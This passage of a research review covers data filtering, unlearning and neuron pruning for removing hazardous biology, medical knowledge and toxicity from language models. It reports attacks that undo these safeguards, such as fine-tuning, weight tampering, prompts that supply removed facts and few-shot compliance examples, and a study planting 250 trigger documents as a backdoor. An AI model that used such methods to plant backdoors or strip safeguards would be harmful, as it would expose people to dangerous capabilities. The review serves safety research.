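The biology columns show the two stricter versions of WMDP, on which guessing gives 25%. All three filtered models scored about the same as guessing when they never saw the options together, so at this size, they did not learn enough from the documents the filter missed to noticeably raise their scores on this test. With the options visible, they still scored 34% or 35%, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

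Filtering barely changed general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but MMLU includes topics such as virology, where some loss was intended. The weak filter probably brought no real benefit, even though its model scored higher on average than the unfiltered one. The difference comes mostly from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered model's score on that test as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another.

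A filter might also delete exam-style text and leave the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers ran the blocklist over almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, then trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on them. Both gained about two points on the biology questions, and the gap of roughly ten points remained.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by *circuit breaking*, a fine-tuning method that redirects the model's activations on harmful text and preserves them on other text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. One would expect this if circuit breaking had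 suppressed the knowledge and filtering had kept the model from learning it.

The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the models' training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They suspect that the main obstacle would be finding good data, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also challenges the explanation, because in some attacks on these models the advantage of filtering disappeared or reversed after a change to the weights that took little compute and left the models' outputs unchanged.

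The models are also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology questions, and they tested only one size. Larger models might infer more of the removed information from the remaining text. Some commercial developers say they filter their training data too, but they publish too little detail for anyone to make the same comparison.

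### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model trained on filtered text can still use the removed facts when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing ones that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the abstract, because that method disrupts how a model processes such text, including text in the prompt. Combining the two methods therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the abstract.

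How serious this is depends on where the hazardous text comes from. If the user could find it with a search engine, the model adds little beyond explanation. A company that serves a closed model could even benefit, by giving vetted users a database of sensitive biology and withholding it from everyone else. But someone who downloads an open model can supply any text they like.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones, using a commercial model to rewrite the forget set in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, while the other changed the text radically and filled it with school-level cell biology. Mixing either version into the annealing phase made the models slightly slower to learn the real material on one test but, surprisingly, often raised their biology scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made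 the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, and that documents rewritten one at a time did not give them a coherent false belief.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked much less well at preventing offensive text and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models trained by Maini and colleagues, one on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They attacked both with 3,900 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, and used GPT-4o to grade the replies to 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to corrupt with a prompt that showed several examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked on both models.

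O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A model cannot easily produce a precise fact about a virus if it was not trained on the few documents that contain it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request needs no special information, so a model that already has the words and grammar can learn to do it from a few examples.

The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of models differed in too many other ways for this comparison to test it well. The chat models were a quarter of the size of the biology models, and a different group trained them on different data with a different filter. A better experiment would remove offensive text from one copy of a corpus and hazardous knowledge from another, then train models of the same size on each.

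### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A model can learn from short passages that a document filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that GPT-2 picked up some French from scattered phrases in English pages, although its developers had tried to train it only on English. They therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Medicine was a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because models small enough to train many times learn too little about real hazards to show whether filtering works.

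Rathi and Radford first labelled the tokens in a sample of text using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They used the medical features of one that other researchers had built for an open Google model. They then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels, which took little enough compute to run over the whole corpus. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token because it needs that context to distinguish a computer virus from a biological one.

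They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. With *loss masking*, the model still reads them but never learns to predict them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The sentence stays intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words by using them to predict the words that follow. *Removal* prevents this by also replacing each flagged token with a placeholder, but it leaves gaps in the text.

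Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a *compute slowdown*. This is the computing power used to train a filtered model divided by the estimated amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

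The 7,000-fold slowdown is a rough estimate. Each model was trained on a number of tokens proportional to its size, so training compute grew with roughly the square of the parameter count, and the largest run used about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond the completed runs. The gap between removing tokens and removing documents is still large enough to take seriously.

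Rathi and Radford's other tests gave similar results. After training to answer questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and only slightly lower in biology. In free-form answers to common health questions, the models trained with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness. One of them produced the answer "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers.

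When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors had progressively less effect. They found that a poor classifier could still be useful if it flagged far more text than necessary. This removed nearly all the medical text, and large enough models still learned most other subjects from what was left, but every model became worse at predicting ordinary text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that this problem might persist at larger scales, since large models with enough training did best on web text with no quality filtering. *Selective gradient masking*, tested in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), handles mislabelled data differently, by training the unwanted content into parameters that developers can later remove.

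Token classifiers had one advantage over document classifiers when labels were poor. Rathi and Radford trained a larger classifier on labels from a much weaker one. The larger classifier became more accurate than the weaker one at classifying tokens, but less accurate at classifying whole documents.

### Why some filtered models relearn so quickly

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical articles and counted the tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, compared with about 3 times as many for loss masking and about 13 times as many for token removal. The result for document filtering looks much weaker than the success O'Brien and colleagues had with it.

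In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found the same weakness and tried to fix it. They removed the most medical documents, which contained 20% of the corpus's tokens, and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. In some runs, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a medical literature database, until its loss on such articles matched the unfiltered model's.

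| Method | Tokens to match the unfiltered model, 113 million parameters | Tokens to match the unfiltered model, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Gradient ascent ruined the trained model in Yao and colleagues' experiment, but it did little damage when Glarou and Jaggi spread it through pre-training. Their largest model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered one, though it lost somewhat more in biology than the model with document filtering alone. Ordinary training between the ascent steps probably repaired most of the harm as it occurred. The method also became more effective relative to filtering with each increase in model size.

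But even two million tokens is less than 1% of O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, and the 0.10 million for document filtering equals about three of their fine-tuning steps. The main reason for the difference is probably how the studies measured knowledge. Loss on medical articles depends on both medical knowledge and familiarity with how such articles are written. The unfiltered model had learned mostly from educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up by learning the style of journal articles before it learned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues used questions that require particular facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject than dangerous virology, and more of it may remain in the filtered text.

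A quick recovery in loss therefore does not prove that the knowledge has returned, and slow recovery on multiple-choice questions may partly reflect how few facts each training document contains. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked how well their models predicted correct answers to medical questions. The models trained with gradient ascent still did worse than those trained with document filtering alone at the end of the longest attacks, which used about 16 million tokens for the largest model.

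### Does removing toxic text backfire?

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two corpora. For some versions, they removed documents above a chosen toxicity score from Perspective API. The more documents they removed, the less toxic text the models wrote, but the worse the models became at recognising toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. The model that recognised toxic text best was trained on data from which they had removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

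Filtering out toxic text also lowered scores on unrelated questions, by 2.7% on average when the filter kept 76% of C4. Longpre and colleagues say the smaller amount of data may be to blame, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept only 73% raised the scores by 1.2%. Which documents a filter removes also matters, and the toxic ones were on average much longer than the others. The researchers had enough compute for only one run per corpus, so small differences may be due to chance.

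Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. They trained models with a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They gave every model the same amount of clean text from C4 and trained each version twice. They then applied several methods of making the output less toxic. One, *steering*, finds the direction in a model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the activations toward the harmless side while the model writes.

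| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, with 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Polite instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
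| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is more toxic. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about minority groups. Without correction, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the model trained only on C4. After every correction it was less toxic than the C4 model, though only slightly with ordinary fine-tuning. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering barely did, and the weakly steered 4chan model was still less toxic on ToxiGen than the strongly steered C4 model. In most of the tests, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data.

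Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the training data, suppressing it also disturbs the concepts that share its direction. More toxic examples give toxicity a more distinct direction. The researchers saw this effect in a toy model. In the language models, more toxic examples also let simple classifiers detect toxicity from the activations more accurately, but only by about one percentage point on average.

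The experiment doesn't show that developers should stop filtering. Adding a lot of text from one extreme forum is different from keeping the scattered toxic pages in a normal web crawl. The benefit also depends on someone applying the correction, so anyone who downloads the uncorrected model gets the more toxic version. The results concern the model's output, which other changes to the training data may also improve. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic behaviour and suppresses the worst ones during training, which made output up to ten times less toxic. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding stories about well-behaved AI systems improved models' behaviour more than filtering out discussion of misbehaving ones.

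Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. In their account, this model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder because the words in an insult are familiar, and only their use makes them toxic. Consistent with this, their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

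The difference between filtering out a subject and filtering out a tone therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The model with document filtering had also lost medical text, yet it learned to refuse ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Loss masking gave slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering. Only token removal made refusal training work better, so the filtering method matters as well as the kind of content. The tests also differed in difficulty, because refusing an entire subject is much simpler than recognising a subtle insult. None of these groups tried both tasks on models filtered in the same way.

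### A fixed number of harmful documents

Larger models usually train on larger corpora, where a given number of harmful documents is a smaller share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this dilution does not protect against deliberate sabotage. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. These documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, so that the model would behave normally until the trigger appeared and then write nonsense.

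The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the number of planted documents again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

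If a few hundred documents are enough however large the corpus, one might expect filters to fail as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale. Part of the conflict disappears once it is clear what they measured. In their experiments, loss on medical text fell with computing power $C$ roughly as a power law, for filtered and unfiltered models alike, but more slowly for the filtered ones:

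$$L_{\text{unfiltered}} = a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{filtered}} = b\,C^{-\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<\alpha$$

Setting the two losses equal gives the slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The exponent of $C$ is positive, so the slowdown grows with scale even though the filtered model keeps getting better at medicine. A large filtered model is further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one is, but it may still perform better on medicine than the small one. For hazardous knowledge, the model's capability matters more than the size of this gap.

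The kind of data explains much of the remaining difference. Planted documents all teach the same simple response to a phrase that appears nowhere else, so nothing in the clean text contradicts it. The documents that a filter misses are varied, and each may cover a different part of a large subject. A corpus can therefore contain many thousands of them without 250 that teach the same thing. But a common topic could still reach that number. If 12,500 documents described a method, a filter with 98% recall would miss 250 of them.

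Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model a method. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and leave open whether complex ones need more examples. A model needs to learn very little to write gibberish on cue, while a laboratory procedure has many steps that must all be right. But larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again at some larger size, if models begin to learn dangerous skills from the few passages the filter misses. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to rule this out.

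## Experiments that cut neurons out of trained models

Filtering training data can't remove harmful content from a model that has already been trained, and few groups can afford to train a replacement. Cutting neurons out of the existing model takes much less computation. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) ran the main experiments in *Dissecting Language Models* on a single consumer graphics card. Their method, *selective pruning*, ranks a model's neurons by how much they matter for the unwanted content and sets the top ones to zero, without retraining the model afterwards. This can work only if the content is stored in particular neurons, which researchers still dispute.

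### How selective pruning works

Selective pruning needs a forget set and a retain set, but no training. A neuron's activation is the number by which it multiplies its output vector before adding the result to the token's vector. Pochinkov and Schoots ran both sets through the model and recorded the activations over samples of 100,000 next-token predictions. Most activations are close to zero most of the time, so they treated zero as a neuron's idle state and measured its importance by its average distance from zero:

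$$I(D,n)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\lvert z_n(d)\rvert$$

Here $z_n(d)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $d$ in the dataset $D$. The neuron's score is the ratio of its importance on the two sets, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero:

$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

A neuron whose activation averages 0.8 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set scores 8, while one that averages 0.8 and 0.7 scores about 1.1. Both are equally active on the unwanted text, but the first is the one to cut because it is barely active on ordinary text.

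The experimenter zeroes the weights into and out of the highest-scoring neurons, runs both datasets through the pruned model, recomputes every score and cuts again. Recomputing helps because removing some neurons changes how the rest behave. When Pochinkov and Schoots ranked the neurons only once, small cuts worked about as well, but with large cuts, removing more neurons sometimes made the model better at the unwanted task.

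They also tried three other measures of importance: how often the activation is above zero, its root mean square, and its standard deviation. The choice sometimes made little difference and sometimes a lot, and the mean absolute activation was the most reliable overall. But an average can hide rare, important uses. A neuron that averages 0.1 on the retain set might have an activation of 0.1 on every token, or of 10 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest. The mean is the same in both cases, but the root mean square is 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that the neurons of a current open model have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. A neuron that is vital to one rare subject could therefore have a low mean and look dispensable, especially if the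 retain set hardly mentions that subject.

### Removing the ability to write code

Pochinkov and Schoots used coding as their main stand-in for a dangerous skill because it is powerful, has good datasets and is safe to study. The forget set was code from GitHub. The retain set was the Pile, a large corpus of general text, without the documents labelled as coming from GitHub. They cut 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time, measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly, and continued until none were left.

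In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, cutting enough neurons to lower accuracy on code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. A 64-fold increase in perplexity on code came with a doubling on general text, which adds 0.69 to the average loss. That is a lot of damage for a model that is supposed to remain useful. Some of it may not reflect a loss of general ability, because the general text still contained code from sources other than GitHub, and a model that has lost its coding ability should do worse on that code. The proposal includes a repair step because of this trade-off.

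The cuts were less selective when the forget set was Python and the retain set was code in many languages. This is discouraging for removing hazardous knowledge, which is usually a small part of a useful subject. Dangerous virology probably resembles the rest of biology at least as closely as Python resembles other programming languages. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't test any hazardous subject.

They also compared feed-forward neurons with attention neurons, which they define as the individual numbers an attention head computes just before its result goes back into the token's vector. For each model, the table shows the largest gap that cutting produced between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on general text. A larger gap means a more selective cut.

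| Model | Trained with dropout | Cutting feed-forward neurons | Cutting attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Cutting whole attention heads was much less selective than cutting either kind of neuron.

Pochinkov and Schoots found that skills were easier to separate in models trained with *dropout*, which switches off a random share of the neurons at every training step. They had expected the opposite, because a model that keeps losing neurons should learn to store information redundantly. They now suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialised, but they can't be sure because the models also differ in their training data and design. If they are right, pruning a single skill would be harder in most new large models, because developers now mostly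 train them without dropout.

### Removing toxic text

For offensive text, Pochinkov and Schoots compared activations on toxic and civil comments from Civil Comments, a labelled collection from news sites. They had each model write 1,000 continuations of a single prompt before and after the cut, and counted how many a classifier rated as toxic. For GPT-2 Large, the prompt was "I don't care if this is controversial". They pruned 0.5% of its attention neurons at a time until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, which took 13 rounds and removed 6.5% of them.

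| Model | Method | Toxic texts before | Toxic texts after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Pruning 6.5% of attention neurons | 3.5% | 0.3% | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | Task arithmetic | 4.8% | 0.8% | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | Pruning 0.5% of attention neurons | 1.5% | 0.1% | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Pruning 0.5% of attention and 0.5% of feed-forward neurons | 1.5% | 0.0% | 7.90 | 7.94 |

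These cuts did far less damage than the coding ones. The rise from 18.0 to 18.5 adds less than 0.03 to the average loss, and the damage to Llama-2-7B was even smaller. Its MMLU score fell only from 33.6 to 33.0, but the intact model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the test could not have shown much damage. The difference from coding makes sense if toxicity is mostly a tendency, because making a model slightly less likely to choose an insult is a smaller change than removing everything it knows about programming.

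However, finding no toxic text in 1,000 samples is weak evidence that a model never writes it. A model that wrote toxic text 0.3% of the time would still produce 1,000 clean samples about one time in twenty, because $0.997^{1000}\approx 0.05$. Each model's samples also all continued the same prompt, whereas RealToxicityPrompts has 100,000, and a cut that works on one prompt may not work on others.

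When Pochinkov and Schoots repeated the same small cut on Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score fell to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. The classifier still flagged none of the model's output as toxic, but only because the output was garbled. The model didn't break down this way when they cut only attention neurons. They suspect that the second round removed a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which the layers' normalisation (the rescaling of vectors between steps) depends on. Because a broken model can get the same toxicity score as a successfully edited one, experimenters have to check general ability after every round.

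Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to remove behaviour more thoroughly than methods that only cover it up. Retraining can bring pruned concepts back, but they didn't retrain their pruned models to check for this, because of the cost.

### Reducing toxicity without cutting neurons

The task arithmetic in the table is a method that Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on toxic comments, which made it more toxic. They then calculated how far each parameter had moved and shifted the original model in the opposite direction:

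$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters, $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ for those of the toxic copy, and $\lambda$ for the size of the shift.

Pochinkov and Schoots took the figures for task arithmetic from Ilharco and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the method. They measured a lower toxicity rate and a higher perplexity for the intact GPT-2 Large than that paper reported, so the two methods' results are not directly comparable. Pruning removed 91% of the toxic texts and task arithmetic 83%, for the same rise in perplexity. But if each method was tested on 1,000 texts, only three toxic texts remained after pruning and eight after task arithmetic, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

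One safety advantage of pruning is that a list of neurons to delete is harder to misuse than a toxic direction. Anyone who has calculated the direction can add it to the model instead of subtracting it, which makes the model more toxic than it was.

Task arithmetic reduced toxicity about as much as pruning did, even though it can change every parameter a little and doesn't require toxicity to be in particular neurons. So a drop in toxicity after a cut doesn't by itself show that the toxicity was located in the cut neurons. A random cut of the same size would be a useful comparison. Pochinkov and Schoots used random cuts as a baseline for coding but report none for toxicity.

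Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used selective pruning as a baseline for their two methods and found a more serious problem with it. They tested it on four models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, using school-level maths problems and short Python exercises. Pruning could remove maths and keep Python, but when they tried the reverse, the models wrote nonsense, even with only 0.01% of the neurons cut (fewer than 50 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B).

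Li, Sun and Weng conclude that programming and maths probably share neurons. They examined two neurons in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and asked GPT-4 to sort the tokens that activated them. Both neurons were most active on programming keywords, operators and brackets, but they also responded to numbers. Shared neurons would explain some loss of maths ability, but they don't fully explain why the models stopped making sense altogether. That failure looks more like the sudden collapse of Llama-2-7B. A handful of neurons that all the model's abilities depend on may have ended up near the top of the ranking.

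Their first method, *Neuron Adjust*, leaves the neurons in place and changes their activations while the model runs. It uses the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input on the forget set ($\mu_f$, $\sigma_f$) and on the retain set ($\mu_r$, $\sigma_r$). When a new value $v$ looks more typical of the forget set, the program will probably replace it with

$$v'=\mu_r-\sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

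The replacement moves $v$ into the normal range for the retain set and flips it to the other side of the mean. The method is more likely to replace $v$ when it is more typical of the forget set. It removed skills with less harm to other abilities than pruning did. But making Llama-3-8B forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also made it much worse at one or more of the others.

Their other method, *Key Space Detection*, uses the activations of all the neurons in a layer. Prompts that need the same skill produce similar lists of activations, so the researchers drew a box around the lists that the forget set produced. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box extending 15 standard deviations from the mean in each direction contained nearly all the maths problems, and no Python exercises fell inside until they widened it past 20. When a new prompt falls inside the box, the program stops the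 model and returns "Your query is not valid." For most skills, the method lowered performance on the targeted skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%, although Li, Sun and Weng report the best of three runs.

Key Space Detection recognises a topic well, but neither it nor Neuron Adjust changes the model's weights, so someone who downloads the model can leave out the extra code. Both methods suppress content without removing it, which may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Their success also suggests that a skill can have a recognisable pattern across thousands of neurons without any neurons being used only for that skill.

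### How many jobs a neuron has

For several years, most researchers who study the insides of neural networks believed that neurons were the wrong place to look for individual concepts. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a model has too few neurons to give each concept its own, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Cutting a neuron to remove one concept would then damage unrelated ones.

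Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, arguing that researchers misread the early examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

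The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations are counted and what is considered a single thing. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University described it as little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood by anyone.

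Other evidence supports the essay, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool researchers had adopted because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Tigges and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

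Tigges and colleagues also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the router-selected experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. The program chose which activations to drop afresh for each token, and a neuron that is useless for one token may be essential for the next, so the result doesn't show that a developer could delete 92% of the neurons. The figure also comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Cutting content out of a larger model may therefore require finding more neurons.

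### How many neurons a piece of content has

Cutting neurons may fail even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function. A neuron with a single clear function can still be needed for both harmful and harmless text, and one piece of content may depend on hundreds of such neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still see how the model recalls it.

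For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model towards the word "John", both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Although this neuron has a single function by most standards, cutting it to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also make the model slightly worse at answering questions about the Bible, and the model might still produce the tool's name using other neurons.

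Hazardous knowledge probably has this structure in most cases. A description of how to make a virus more dangerous combines facts about genes, proteins and laboratory methods. The danger comes from combining them, and a model needs nearly all of the individual facts for ordinary biology. Cutting enough of the neurons involved to break the dangerous combination would also break many harmless combinations, while cutting only a few might leave the dangerous one intact.

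According to Cammarata, neurons tend to start responding to more related things during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself". Such a neuron is less messy than one that responds to an arbitrary mixture, but cutting it could still remove related material, which experimenters often want to keep. Larger models might make selective cuts easier. In Cammarata's experiments with image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and bigger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave similarly, a large model might have separate neurons for narrow subjects that share a neuron in a small one. None of these studies tested whether that makes hazardous knowledge easier to cut.

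Offensive text is a better candidate for neuron removal. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the activations also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Some neurons therefore seem strongly connected to particular kinds of text and behaviour, but a model may also need some of them to recognise abuse. Shone and Dunlap also tested unlearning methods on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of them seemed to hide the facts instead of removing them.

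### When other parts take over

Cutting the right neurons may still not be enough, because other parts of the model can take over their function. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they switched off one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. They called this the *hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. The compensation happens as soon as the layer is off, without any training, so it is different from relearning.

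Self-repair causes problems for a method that ranks neurons by their activity. A backup neuron may be almost inactive while the main one works, so it gets a low score and the first round of cuts leaves it in place. It becomes active only after the main neuron is removed. Pochinkov and Schoots give this as a reason for recomputing the scores after every round, and it might also explain why accuracy on code sometimes rose again when they didn't recompute them. Recomputing can catch only the backups that become active on the forget set, so it would miss one that responds to differently worded questions.

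The same compensation can also protect abilities that the experimenter wants to keep. It makes the effects of a cut harder to predict from a map of the intact model.

### Whether a map helps to change the model

In a 2023 paper on facts, Hase and colleagues questioned whether such maps are useful. Researchers had been locating facts with *causal tracing*. In this method, they garble the subject of a sentence, such as "the Eiffel Tower" in a sentence about which city it is in, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations one place at a time to see where this brings the right answer back. Hase and colleagues edited facts in different layers and found that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would work best. They could often change a fact in a layer where tracing had not located it.

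This result is weaker evidence against cutting than it may seem. An edit only has to make the model give a new answer, and a later layer can do that by overriding an earlier one, so the old fact may still be where tracing found it. But the result does show that finding where a model uses a fact doesn't establish where to intervene. Experimenters who rank neurons by activity rely on those two places being close.

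Further training causes another difficulty because it can change which parts of the model a task depends on. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tracked the *circuit* for each task, the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour. They measured how far each circuit moved by adding up the changes in each connection's effect on the output. All the circuits shifted during training, even when the model had already mastered the task. The attention parts moved much more than the feed-forward parts.

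Chen and colleagues then asked whether knowing the original model's circuit helps in choosing which parts to train. They updated all the parameters, only the components in the circuit, or an equal number of random components. On arithmetic, training the circuit worked no better than training random components. They repeated the comparison for unlearning, using WMDP's biology questions and *induction*, the skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They used OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, to measure what the model kept.

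| Parts updated | Accuracy on WMDP biology | OpenBookQA afterwards | Accuracy on induction | OpenBookQA afterwards |
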